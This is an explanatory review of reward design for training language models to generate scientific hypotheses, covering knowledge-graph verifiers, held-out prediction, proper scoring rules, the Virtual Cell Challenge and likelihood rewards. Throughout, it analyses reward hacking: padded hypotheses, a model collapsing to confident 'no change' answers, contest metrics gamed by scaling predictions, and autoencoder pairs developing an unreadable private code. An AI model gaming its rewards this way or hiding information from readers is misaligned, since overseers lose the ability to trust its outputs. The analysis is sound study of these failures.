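On the graph WN18RR, the average Jaccard score was 71.5% before reinforcement learning, 74.8% after training with the Jaccard index alone as the measure of fit, and 77.0% after training with all three measures. The overlap coefficient would be a bad reward by itself. For the three diseases, a query that returns only lupus gets a perfect 1, and so does a query that returns every entity in DBpedia50, although the second query's Jaccard score is about 0.0001.

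None of these measures favours simple hypotheses. Without constraints, the model rarely wrote a query with a single relation, even when one would have been enough. In one test, the researchers told CtrlHGen to include the BAFTA Award for Best Sound in a hypothesis about entities that seemed unrelated to it. The model attached the award with a logical "or" and kept a high score. The researchers present this as a strength, and it does show that the model can follow instructions, but the award is padding in an explanation. A clause after "or" doesn't lower the score if it returns no extra entities. A policy could attach an invented regulator to a good account of AARS in the same way.

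Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deductive and Abductive Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs with Masked Diffusion Model*, describe DARK, a system that can generate both the observation and the hypothesis during training. This gives it more freedom to explore, but a policy that chooses its own observations can keep producing the same easy observation-hypothesis pair because it scores well. To prevent this, the researchers start from a real pair with parts hidden and mix in ordinary tasks. The table gives average Jaccard scores in per cent.

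| System | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | DBpedia50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shown nearby triples | 4.0 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| AbductiveKGR | 66.0 | 72.6 | 64.3 |
| DARK | 67.2 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| CtrlHGen, told the query's structure | 65.5 | 77.0 | 73.8 |

GPT-4o is an old model, but GPT-5 with extended reasoning also managed only 18.7% on CtrlHGen's version of the FB15k-237 task.

*One Hypothesis Is Not Enough* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents HypoAgent, which uses a biomedical graph to revise hypotheses after training instead of rewarding them during it. A small trained model proposes a query, and a program runs each part of it to find which parts miss the observed entities. A language model then suggests changes, for up to three rounds. On two graphs, BioKG and PharmKG8k, HypoAgent had average Jaccard scores of 0.885 and 0.826, compared with 0.718 and 0.633 for a single attempt by CtrlHGen.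 The best of several CtrlHGen attempts scored only 0.758 and 0.704, so most of the gain came from the revisions.

Running a query does check a hypothesis, but only against what the graph contains. In all four projects, a program produced the observations by running a query on the graph. A perfect hypothesis therefore always exists in the graph's vocabulary, and van Fraassen's bad lot can arise only if the policy searches too little. A biologist who sees ATAD2B change can't assume that the graph can express the true cause, which may involve a protein or a relation that the graph lacks.

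The program also treats missing links as false when it runs a query, despite the open-world assumption. In a test reported with CtrlHGen, Grok-3 proposed that a group of singers including Justin Bieber and Kendrick Lamar had all made hip-hop music. The graph doesn't list Bieber as a hip-hop singer, so Gao, Bai and colleagues count this as a conflict between the model's knowledge and the graph's. But Bieber has recorded with several rappers, so the error may be in the graph.

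A property that several things share also need not explain anything about them. That hydroxychloroquine treats three diseases doesn't explain why anyone has them. The method would come closer to explanation if the observations came from an experiment. Suppose silencing AARS changes 40 genes, and the graph lists 60 targets of a stress regulator, 20 of them among the 40. The hypothesis "these are the regulator's targets" scores 20/80 = 0.25. If the regulator also controls 10 more of the changed genes but nobody has recorded it, the score should have been 30/80, or about 0.38. A rival hypothesis could therefore score higher just because its entry in the graph is more complete.

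### Which genes and mechanisms get credit?

If a gene has no entries in the knowledge base, every explanation involving its functions gets a keyword score of zero for that gene, which leaves no differences in that score for GRPO to learn from. The knowledge in the training signal therefore comes only from genes that someone has already studied. Istrate and colleagues don't break down their results by how well annotated the genes are, so the size of this bias in rbio1 is unknown.

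*Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation Predictors* gives some indirect evidence on how much the gaps matter. It predicts the effect of switching off a gene by averaging the measured effects for the gene's neighbours in a knowledge graph. This simple method beat all but one of the more complex models in the comparison, and for 60% of genes it came close to the limit set by experimental noise, so knowledge graphs clearly contain real information about perturbations. The genes the method predicted badly tended to have fewer neighbours with measured effects, as expected if sparse records do harm. But the number of neighbours varied widely among both well and badly predicted genes, and the weakness of a gene's effect mattered more.

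The same study compared the graph's choice of related genes with a language model's. Between 30% and 50% of the genes overlapped, and dropping the model's extra choices did not change the accuracy of its predictions. A verifier that refused credit for those extra genes would have lost little on average. However, the predictions improved when the researchers trained a language model to add and remove neighbours, rewarding it for accuracy on measured data. So the graph lacked some useful links or contained some misleading ones, and the researchers needed measurements to find them.

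A new mechanism fares worst because it isn't in the database. HypoAgent's test cases have a similar problem, since Gao, Cai and colleagues chose ones where the correct query has answers missing from the training graph, which guides the revisions. If the correct query returns eight of the ten observed entities in that graph and nothing else, it scores 0.8, and a wrong query that returns nine and nothing else will beat it. HypoAgent still did much better than a single attempt when the researchers scored it on the fuller graph, so an incomplete graph can be a useful guide. But they had split the links at random. The links missing from a real database probably cluster around genes and processes that few people have studied, where the recorded facts are much less help.

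The final test can miss these errors if it draws on the same source as the training data. Kansal and Jha took their training questions, rewards and test questions from one graph, which they describe as a way to keep training and evaluation consistent. They checked for memorisation and found that only 1.0% of test questions shared a full chain of three triples with a training question. The model did slightly worse on those (78.4%) than on questions with no shared triples (82.0%), so it is unlikely to have memorised whole chains. But this check doesn't detect mistakes in the graph. If a triple is wrong, the model is trained on it, rewarded for repeating it and marked correct for it on the test.

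The shared source also favours Kansal and Jha's 14-billion-parameter model in some comparisons. It beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had not trained on questions from this pipeline. QwQ-Med-3, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on similar data, is a fairer comparison. When both models answered by majority vote, the smaller one was 9.4 points ahead on the hardest questions and 2.5 points behind on the easiest. Kansal and Jha also cite an earlier project that used language models to judge reasoning over a knowledge graph, but its gains transferred poorly to diagnosis. They attribute this to the lack of a suitable training curriculum, but a test on real patients' records would be better evidence that their own method avoids the problem.

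rbio1's Gene Ontology runs had an independent test, because PerturbQA's labels come from laboratory measurements. That is how the excess of "yes" answers came to light, while a test built from the Gene Ontology might have shown only that the model knew more about genes. Researchers could estimate the cost to new mechanisms in a similar spirit by scoring explanations with a ten-year-old release of the Gene Ontology and then with the current one. Those that gained credit in between would show how often the older verifier had turned away a mechanism that biologists went on to confirm.

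## Can an explanation be rewarded for what it predicts?

A knowledge base can check an explanation only against what somebody has already recorded. Measurements can check a mechanism that no database contains, as long as the explanation implies something about them. Held-out prediction turns this into a reward in four steps:

1. Researchers split their data and show the policy one part.
2. The policy writes a hypothesis in ordinary language.
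3. A second language model, the *interpreter*, reads the hypothesis and some questions about the withheld part, and gives a probability for each possible answer.
4. A program compares these probabilities with the withheld measurements, and the resulting score is the reward.

Suppose the policy is given the effects of silencing AARS in HepG2 cells and has to explain the change in ATAD2B. The withheld question is whether ATAD2B also changes when GARS is silenced. GARS encodes the enzyme that loads a different amino acid, glycine. If the change in ATAD2B comes from a stress programme set off by a shortage of loaded carriers, silencing GARS should probably cause it too, whichever amino acid is missing. If it comes from the AARS enzyme binding to the ATAD2B gene, silencing GARS should make no difference. The probabilities below are illustrative, and the reward is 1 minus the squared error.

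| Hypothesis | Interpreter's probability of a change | Reward if ATAD2B changes | Reward if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| General stress programme | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Slower cell division | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| "The cells reacted in some way" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The AARS enzyme sits on ATAD2B (an invention) | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.99 |

A verifier that checks only whether silencing AARS changes ATAD2B gives all four the same reward, but this one distinguishes between them. It needs only experiments that silence one gene at a time, which large screens have already done for thousands of genes.

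The interpreter must answer the questions from the written hypothesis alone. If the policy answered them itself, it could use patterns it had noticed in the data but never written down, as Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*. The reward would then measure the policy's unwritten analysis, and the hypothesis might contribute nothing to the answers.

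An interpreter that gets feedback from the data causes a similar problem. In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025), one model writes an English rule for transforming lists of numbers and another turns the rule into a Python program. If the program fails on the known examples, the system revises it and tries again. The system tests only the final program on the held-out example. A correct final program doesn't show that the written rule was correct, because the revisions may have fixed the rule's errors.

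### Why the score should be a proper one

The obvious reward, the probability that the interpreter gave to whatever happened, encourages it to overstate its confidence. Suppose the evidence justifies a 70% probability of a change. Stating 0.7 earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while claiming certainty of a change earns 0.70.

A *proper scoring rule* is one whose average score is highest when the stated probability equals the real one. The Brier score is the best-known example. If the real probability is q and the stated one is p, the average squared error is

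$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term is the same whatever one states, and the first is zero only when p = q. The log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper. It is harsher on confident mistakes, and has no lower limit for someone who claims certainty and is wrong. With q = 0.7, the average scores are:

| Stated probability | Probability of what happened | 1 − squared error | Log score |
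|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.71 | −1.39 |

The policy influences these probabilities by how definitely it writes, though it doesn't state them. IBE-Eval's measure of hedging was easy to game because deleting "might" from a wrong explanation didn't lower its score. Here the same deletion makes the interpreter more confident, which lowers the score when the explanation is wrong.

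GRPO can favor overconfident hypotheses even when the reward is a Brier score. Suppose a change has a 70% chance of occurring, and each group contains two hypotheses, one that leads the interpreter to assign it a probability of 0.7 and one that leads it to assign 0.99. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the bolder hypothesis gets an advantage of +1 when the change occurs and −1 when it doesn't, however large the gap in reward. Its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training favors it even though its average Brier reward is lower. Leaving out the division fixes the problem, and averaging each hypothesis's score over many questions before comparing it with the others mostly fixes it.

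### Planting a known mechanism in real data

Real datasets rarely come with a certified explanation, so it is hard to tell whether explanations that score well on prediction are more likely to be true. In MechHypoBench, a benchmark from October 2026, Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the mechanism themselves. They turned a claim about a mechanism from a published paper into a graph of processes with numerical functions, then paired it with an unrelated real dataset by matching four roles: the factor under study, its context, what happened beforehand, and the stage of the process. In their chemistry example, these are a reactant's concentration, the state of a catalyst's surface, the catalyst's pretreatment, and the stage of the reaction.

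The dataset supplies the combinations of conditions, with the gaps and clusters of real sampling. The planted mechanism computes the outcome for each combination, and the researchers add noise. They also replace terms specific to the original field so that an agent can't solve the task just by remembering the paper. The 300 tasks draw on 244 papers and 150 datasets from 14 scientific fields.

Each question is a *matched comparison* of two withheld conditions that differ in exactly one of the four roles. For example, one condition may have a higher concentration but the same surface, pretreatment and stage. The question is whether the outcome rises, falls or stays the same. A task counts as hard if a simple baseline that treats each factor separately gets at least six of ten comparisons wrong.

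One fixed interpreter, GPT-5.6 Terra, read the agents' hypotheses and several control texts. The "shuffled" control gave it a mismatched hypothesis, and the "empty" control gave it none. Lower log loss (the log score with its sign reversed) is better.

| Text given to the interpreter | Correct, easy | Correct, hard | Log loss, easy | Log loss, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% | 0.165 | 0.133 |
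| True mechanism, in words | 87.6% | 82.9% | 0.458 | 0.538 |
| Best agent (Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol) | 64.9% | 50.8% | 0.926 | 1.323 |
| AI-Scientist-v2, a research system | 59.2% | 43.8% | 1.031 | 1.448 |
| Shuffled | 38.1% | 39.9% | 2.916 | 3.146 |
| Empty | 16.7% | 16.8% | 1.935 | 2.002 |

The best agent was 22.7 percentage points behind the true mechanism stated in words on easy tasks and 32.1 points behind on hard ones. Some of that gap may come from unfinished work. The general-purpose agents produced valid output on 214 to 289 of the 300 tasks, depending on the configuration, and a missing hypothesis got the empty control's score. Some of the gap also comes from missed patterns. When Xie and colleagues gave two of the agents a summary of how the outcome varied across conditions, accuracy rose by 10 points for both.

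In the controls, a hypothesis about the wrong mechanism led to more than twice as many correct comparisons as no hypothesis. A policy rewarded for accuracy would therefore learn that giving any definite explanation is better than giving none. Under log loss, the wrong hypothesis scored worse than no hypothesis.

The log loss also shows that the interpreter was overconfident when it had no hypothesis to read. Always giving each of the three directions a probability of one third would produce a log loss of 1.10, and the interpreter did much worse than that. On hard tasks, it did worse than 1.10 even with the best agent's hypotheses. If the interpreter is overconfident, a proper score will penalize a reasonable hypothesis for the interpreter's mistakes, and a policy might learn to add hedges just to make the interpreter's predictions less confident.

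MechHypoBench is a test, and Xie and colleagues did not train a model on its scores. The true mechanism scores 9 to 15 points higher when written in equations than in words, so using the scores as a reward would also encourage the policy to write formulas even where a biologist would want a sentence.

### What training on predictions has achieved

Most published training runs have used only parts of this design. Gao and colleagues' knowledge-graph systems come close to the full design, but they score a hypothesis on the same observations that the policy received.

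*Calibrated Reinforcement Learning for LLM-Guided Perturbation Screen Design* (Thieme, 2026), a student project at Stanford, used withheld laboratory results and a proper score, but no interpreter. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, first learned to imitate 952 successful answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to PerturbQA questions. It then trained with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation. For each pair of genes, it answered yes or no and gave a probability p of a change. The reward was 1 for a right answer, plus 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the change occurred and 0 if not.

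F1 rose from 0.580 after imitation to 0.749. In a cell line absent from training, F1 was 0.745, compared with 0.428 for the imitation model. But rewarding only right answers gave 0.730, and each figure has a margin of error of about 0.03, so the Brier term may have added nothing. Calibration (how well stated confidence matches the share of right answers) improved by a similarly uncertain amount.

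A proper score also didn't prevent reward hacking. When Thieme removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, F1 fell to 0.43 within 240 steps. The model had learned to answer "no change" with high confidence, which earns a good Brier score when most pairs don't change. It must still have answered yes sometimes, because otherwise its F1 would have been zero. As in rbio1's simulator runs, the reward didn't test the explanation.

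*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) rewards a model for reasoning that correctly identifies which of two research ideas worked better. Reinforcement learning alone led to consistent reward hacking and incomplete reasoning, so the researchers first trained the model to imitate worked examples. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) trains a model to write hypotheses, using assessments of its work rather than measured outcomes. It uses later publications only for comparison. In preliminary ratings, people scored the 27-billion-parameter model's hypotheses higher than GPT-6 Luna's on importance and plausibility. Successive revisions improved the human score by only 0.07 on average.

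Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) come closest to the full loop in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, but they explain a different kind of observation, the activations, or lists of numbers, inside a language model as it processes a text. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that this is why the researchers trained a second copy of the model to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The first copy, which writes the description, gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is.

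After an initial stage of imitation, the reconstructions captured 30–40% of the variation in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%, and the descriptions became more informative about things like a user's occupation. The descriptions also helped the researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was treating the users as native Russian speakers. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

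This differs from held-out prediction in two ways. The second model reconstructs the first model's input, so no outcome is withheld. The more serious difference is that the two models train together.

### High scores without an explanation

A hypothesis can help the interpreter by listing data. Instead of explaining the ATAD2B change, a policy could write "ATAD2B rose, and so did these twelve genes, while these nine fell." The interpreter could then guess the withheld genes by their resemblance to the listed ones. Limiting the hypothesis's length makes this harder, and so does asking about a different intervention, as with GARS.

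When the interpreter trains alongside the policy, the two can also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They rely on the imitation stage and a penalty for drifting from it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested these safeguards on Qwen2.5-7B by starting one pair of models from deliberately false descriptions. By the end of training, a language-model judge rated 99.3% of the claims in the pair's descriptions implausible, yet the pair still captured 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for a pair that started from sensible descriptions. In that second pair, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training while the reward improved.

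Most of the useful information may be in a small part of the text. A version that described only the last words of each passage captured 67%. The false descriptions usually quoted those words correctly, and their false claims may still have followed patterns the second model could decode.

In another of that study's experiments, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description, and training removed the sentence in fewer than 100 steps. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so the unvarying sentence wasted space. A tight limit therefore removes padding, but it rewards a dense code as readily as a good summary. Freezing the interpreter, as Xie and colleagues did, prevents it from learning the code, though a policy could still find phrases that happen to sway it.

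The interpreter was also probably trained on text about AARS, GARS and the stress response, so it might answer correctly regardless of the hypothesis. Subtracting the empty control's score from the reward does not correct for this under GRPO, because every answer in a group loses the same amount. The interpreter's prior knowledge shrinks the score differences between hypotheses. It may also favor a hypothesis that triggers recall by naming a famous experiment over one that explains the change.

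Dropping questions that the interpreter answers well without any hypothesis would help more. Disguising the names, as MechHypoBench does, would also help more, but a policy given only "gene 17" can't use anything biologists know about AARS.

Withheld results can also leak to the policy if somebody published them before its training data were collected. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) had a model write scientific laws and then searched later papers for evidence about them. For laws written to be accurate, 88% of the evidence was supportive when the model worked from memory, and 90% when it had access to the literature. Only about half of the laws had any relevant paper, and laws written to be novel did much worse. The high figures may reflect good theorizing, but a model that had already seen the later results, or that stuck to what everyone expects, could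 produce similar figures.

Training also leaks the withheld results, but more slowly. Suppose a policy writes 10,000 worthless hypotheses, each with a 50% chance of being right on each of 100 withheld yes-or-no results. The best of them will get nearly 70 right by luck. GRPO reinforces whatever scored well, so after enough steps with the same results, the policy will have learned from them even though they never appear in the prompt. A fair test needs results that never contributed to a reward.

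### Predicting an outcome without explaining it

Social scientists already apply this standard. *The Measurement Revolution* (2026) argues that evidence for a generated hypothesis must come from held-out data that the procedure never used, and that under this condition it doesn't matter whether the hypothesis came from an expert's intuition or a language model. It cites a procedure that looked for features of faces and proposed "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", both of which were validated on new data.

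But a hypothesis can pass that test without explaining anything. Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, give an example from speeches in the US Congress. Earlier methods found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts a Republican speaker, and the prediction was accurate on held-out speeches. The phrase goes with whichever party holds the majority, which was the Republicans in most of the speeches. In other sessions the effect reverses. The held-out speeches had the same imbalance, so testing on them didn't expose the mistake.

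Their own system, ExperiGen, pairs a language model that proposes hypotheses with one that tests them statistically and looks for such hidden causes. For instance, if longer counterarguments seem more persuasive, the second model checks whether that is only because they cite more sources. The first model then uses the results to refine its hypothesis. The threshold for significance gets stricter with each attempt, because ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

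Across ten tasks, ExperiGen's hypotheses predicted outcomes 7 to 17 percentage points better than those of earlier methods. Data scientists who reviewed the hypotheses judged fewer than 5% to be false discoveries, compared with 20–25% for the earlier methods. Sengupta and colleagues didn't train either model, but the same tests could supply a reward. In an experiment with a large consumer brand, they also used hypotheses about what makes people sign up through a form, and they report an effect of +344%.

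An experiment like that rules out the kind of error in the congressional example. Making a member of Congress say "I ask unanimous consent" wouldn't change the member's party, so the hypothesis would fail. MechHypoBench's matched comparisons work the same way, changing one condition and holding the others fixed.

For gene perturbations, the repair only partly works. Silencing AARS is already an intervention, so apart from stray hits on neighbouring genes, a change in ATAD2B is a real effect of the silencing. But the route from AARS to ATAD2B is still unknown. Silencing GARS helps a little, but cells without it would probably divide more slowly too, so slower division still gets 0.60 in the table. To separate the two explanations, the withheld experiment has to interfere with something on only one route, such as the stress sensor.

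One can also predict what an intervention will do without knowing how it works, by looking up what the same intervention did elsewhere.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

A public contest shows how far one can get by such means. The Arc Institute, a research institute in California, runs the Virtual Cell Challenge, in which teams predict how silencing a gene changes the activity of all the others. These are predictions under intervention, scored on measurements that the teams haven't seen. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, more than 1,200 teams submitted results to the first contest, which used 300 perturbations of human embryonic stem cells and three metrics:

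- The *perturbation discrimination score* asks whether each predicted effect is closer to its own true effect than to the effects of other perturbations.
- The *differential expression score* asks whether the model found the right set of genes that rose or fell.
- The *mean absolute error* is the average size of the mistake across all genes.

Teams found they could raise the first score by scaling up their predictions. Suppose silencing gene A changes two other genes by 4 and 2, and silencing gene B changes them by 1 and −1. A model that underestimates the changes predicts 1 and 0.2 for gene A. Adding up the differences, this is 4.8 away from A's true effect and only 1.2 away from B's, so the prediction seems to match the wrong gene. Multiplied by 40, the prediction becomes 40 and 8, which is 42 away from A and 48 away from B. It now counts as correct, because at that scale which gene is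 closer depends mainly on whether the signs agree.

The average error, meanwhile, has grown from 2.4 to 21. Predicting no change would have given an error of 3. The third metric should have penalized this, but the rules didn't penalize a team for doing worse than a simple baseline. Almost every model was already worse than the baseline, so larger errors didn't lower its score. The third-placed team tuned its scaling factor for the discrimination score, and the second-placed team designed its model around the fact that this score carried about twice the weight of differential expression.

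A student team tried tricks that used even less biology, as claudiachu99 describes in *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*. The organizers had published the number of cells measured for each perturbation. Since harmful perturbations leave fewer cells, the team could estimate how many genes had changed without knowing which gene was silenced. It then marked the most active genes as changed, because those had changed most often in the training data.

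Teams also submitted their own unperturbed cells for comparison, so the students worked out that they could set those cells close to zero. Every active gene would then seem to have risen enormously. On the training data, this nearly doubled the best score that their earlier methods had achieved on the validation set, though they had the idea too late to try it there. In an early test, borrowing results from the training gene with the most similar *name* beat borrowing from the gene with the most similar Gene Ontology entries. (The organizers later corrected the scoring, and the name method left about half the genes unperturbed, so the comparison is rough.)

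Not all the simple entries were tricks. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes a method from 1970 that led the leaderboard for a while and finished 15th. The 14th-placed team, whose model trained in minutes, complained that the field lacked robust and biologically meaningful metrics (pablormier, *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*). The winners reported that purely AI-based approaches didn't consistently beat statistical baselines on two of the three metrics. Their own model took as input how often each gene had changed in the training data.

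Arc didn't want to change the rules in the middle of the contest, so it added a Generalist Prize worth as much as first place. It ranked the 50 highest-scoring final entries on seven metrics, the original three plus four others. Altos Labs, a company that studies ageing, won with the best average rank, though it wasn't among the top three in the main contest. Few teams could have tuned their models to a prize added so late, so it was probably a better test than if the seven metrics had been announced at the start.

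Arc changed both the task and the scoring for 2026. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) says that a narrow scoring function invites teams to optimize the metric instead of the biology, and replaces the old score with a combination of six metrics. Teams got no training set, only a list of genes to silence and unperturbed cells from six new cell lines, three for practice and three for the final. They could use any other data they liked.

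The sequencing company Illumina announced in November that it had won (Illumina, 2026). It scored 0.4399, ahead of FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, at 0.3348 and a team from the drug company Xaira at 0.3263. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, says that the leading teams all started from real measurements of the same perturbations in other cell lines and adjusted them to the new cell lines. Public data on the leukaemia line K562 already covered 277 of the 300 genes. Xaira had a large model trained on more than 37 million cells, but it too combined the model's output with existing experimental data.

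This is a sensible way to predict, and probably what a biologist would do, but it is limited exactly where an explanation would be useful. In Arc's analysis of the ten best models on the practice data, the predicted effects of silencing a gene had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 between cell lines, compared with 0.55 in the real measurements. The models had learned what cells have in common but missed much of how they differ. According to DeepTech, Arc adviser David Burke said that the models don't yet add much to a direct measurement in another line.

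They also predicted far too many changes. A typical perturbation significantly changed between 22 and 44 genes in the practice lines, while Illumina's model predicted about 500 and Xaira's between 122 and 136. Illumina won anyway, so a model can evidently score well on the six metrics despite predicting many wrong genes. The score still depended partly on how a model generated individual cells. Changing only that, with the same average predictions, could move the result by 0.004, twice the gap between third and fourth place.

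A verifier for hypotheses could avoid rewarding this sort of transfer by testing cases where it fails. Suppose silencing AARS changes ATAD2B in HepG2 but not in K562. Copying the K562 result then gives the wrong answer. If both lines were stressed, "the cells were stressed" doesn't explain the different results either. A better explanation would have to include a difference between the two lines, such as how much of the stress sensor each one makes. Measurements of unperturbed cells could show whether that difference exists.

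## Can a language model's own probabilities serve as the reward?

Held-out prediction needs a second model to interpret the hypothesis. But the policy is itself a language model and can compute the probability of any text. Researchers can let it write reasoning, append a text they already trust, and reward the reasoning for making that text more probable. They then don't need a program to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

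The trusted text could be an observation, such as "ATAD2B rises". The reasoning is then the explanation, and the reward is the explanation's likelihood, P(E | H). The text could also be an expert's explanation, in which case the model is rewarded for reasoning that leads to the expert's words. Most published work resembles the second case, because it uses questions that have reference answers.

### Reasoning as a hidden variable

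Write x for the question, c for the reasoning and a* for the trusted text. The policy π writes c first and then an answer, so its overall probability of producing a* is a sum over everything it might have written on the way:

$$\pi(a^* \mid x) = \sum_c \pi(c \mid x)\,\pi(a^* \mid x, c)$$

Nobody can add up every possible c, and a few samples give a biased estimate of the sum's logarithm. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, maximize a smaller quantity that samples can estimate. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

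$$\log \pi(a^* \mid x) \;\ge\; \sum_c \pi(c \mid x)\,\log \pi(a^* \mid x, c)$$

The right-hand side is the average reward when the reward for each piece of reasoning c is log π(a* | x, c). The paper's algorithm, JEPO, raises this average by reinforcing reasoning that gets a higher reward and by training the model directly to write a* after the reasoning.

Suppose a* is "ATAD2B rises" and the policy writes two hypotheses equally often, one about a stress programme and one about slower division. It gives a* a probability of 0.8 after the first and 0.2 after the second. The overall probability of a* is then 0.5, and its log is −0.693. The bound is ½ log 0.8 + ½ log 0.2 = −0.916. The gap of 0.223 is the KL divergence between the policy's 50–50 mix and the posterior, which by Bayes' rule is 80% stress and 20% slower division.

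Training continues past 80–20 because the bound keeps rising, from −0.50 there to −0.22 when the policy drops slower division altogether.

The better version of JEPO averages the probabilities of several samples before taking the logarithm. With two samples, the bound in this example tightens from −0.92 to −0.80. Tang and colleagues mostly used four samples.

### Four versions of the reward

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriFree, which uses the probability itself as the reward, without the logarithm. If only one string counts as correct, an exact checker would give a reward of 1 with probability π(a* | x, c). Using that probability as the reward gives the same average with less noise. The researchers trained only on reference answers shorter than seven tokens.

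The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so one unexpected synonym can make it very small. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean instead. If the token probabilities change from 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9, the product grows fivefold but the mean only rises from 0.537 to 0.550. This tolerance is a drawback for explanations. If the probability of the word "raises" in a ten-token reference drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the mean falls by only 0.08, even though the direction of the effect may be the most important part of the explanation.

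RLPR also subtracts the reference answer's score without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. The subtraction alone changes nothing under GRPO, as with the empty control in held-out prediction.

*NOVER* (2025) ranks the answers in a group by *perplexity*, which measures how surprising the reference is per token (lower is better), as scored by a slowly updated copy of the policy. The formula also divides the average surprise by 1 + log(length of the reasoning), which seems to reward padding. For example, 100 tokens of reasoning that give the reference's tokens a typical probability of 0.37 would rank below 1,000 tokens that give them only 0.27. A separate efficiency bonus doesn't fix this, because it goes only to reasoning that is both shorter and better ranked.

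All four methods need a reference answer, but none needs a separately trained verifier. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Method | Model and tests | Before | After | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro (a multiple-choice exam) | 59.8 | 67.2 | 65.9 with a trained verifier |
| RLPR | Qwen2.5-7B, seven exams in science and mathematics | 40.9 | 53.6 | 52.0 with a trained verifier |
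| NOVER | Qwen2.5-7B, seven tasks including stories and translation | 31.1 | 47.3 | 38.9 with imitation of the references |

VeriFree scored 49.4 when Yu and colleagues ran it on their own model and tests. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with JEPO scored about 70% on MATH, a set of competition problems, which was modestly better than reinforcement learning with an exact checker.

### Short answers and long ones

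Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards under the same conditions, using two models with three billion parameters. Two of their datasets had short mathematical answers that a program can check. The other two had long answers that it can't: mathematical proofs and replies to general instructions. These are their results for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH and on proofs:

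| Reward | MATH, most likely answer | MATH, sampled answer | MATH, perplexity | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.2% | 16.6% | 8.92 | 3.27 | 226 |
| Exact check | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 | | |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 | 3.27 | 225 |
| Average probability (as in RLPR) | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 | 2.77 | 5 |
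| JEPO | | | | 2.78 | 14 |
| Imitation, no reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 | 2.77 | 5 |

On MATH, all the rewards worked about equally well when the model gave its most likely answer, but they differed in how the model spread its probability over the alternatives. The log-probability reward is the log score from the previous section, which is proper and heavily penalizes a model for giving the reference answer almost no chance. The plain probability is the improper score that encourages overconfidence, and the perplexities reflect this. With the log-probability reward, the model spreads its probability more widely, so a randomly sampled answer is more often wrong.

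On proofs, the model learned nothing when the reward was the plain probability. At a perplexity of 3.27 per token, a 200-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰³, so the reward is practically zero whatever reasoning the model writes. These runs didn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation. The log-probability stays usable at that scale, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues recommend it as the only reward that performed well in every setting.

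"Performed well" means that on proofs the model matched imitation, which it did by no longer reasoning. The five tokens in the last column are just the formatting that the imitation model also produces. The starting model had assigned the reference text a higher probability after shorter reasoning, so training rewarded shorter reasoning from the first step. On mathematics with short answers, the reasoning shrank at first and then recovered.

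Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to keep the model's reasoning long with a length penalty and with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. Both worked but made the results worse. Training the model beforehand to write proofs after reasoning also kept the length stable, but the results only matched those of imitation.

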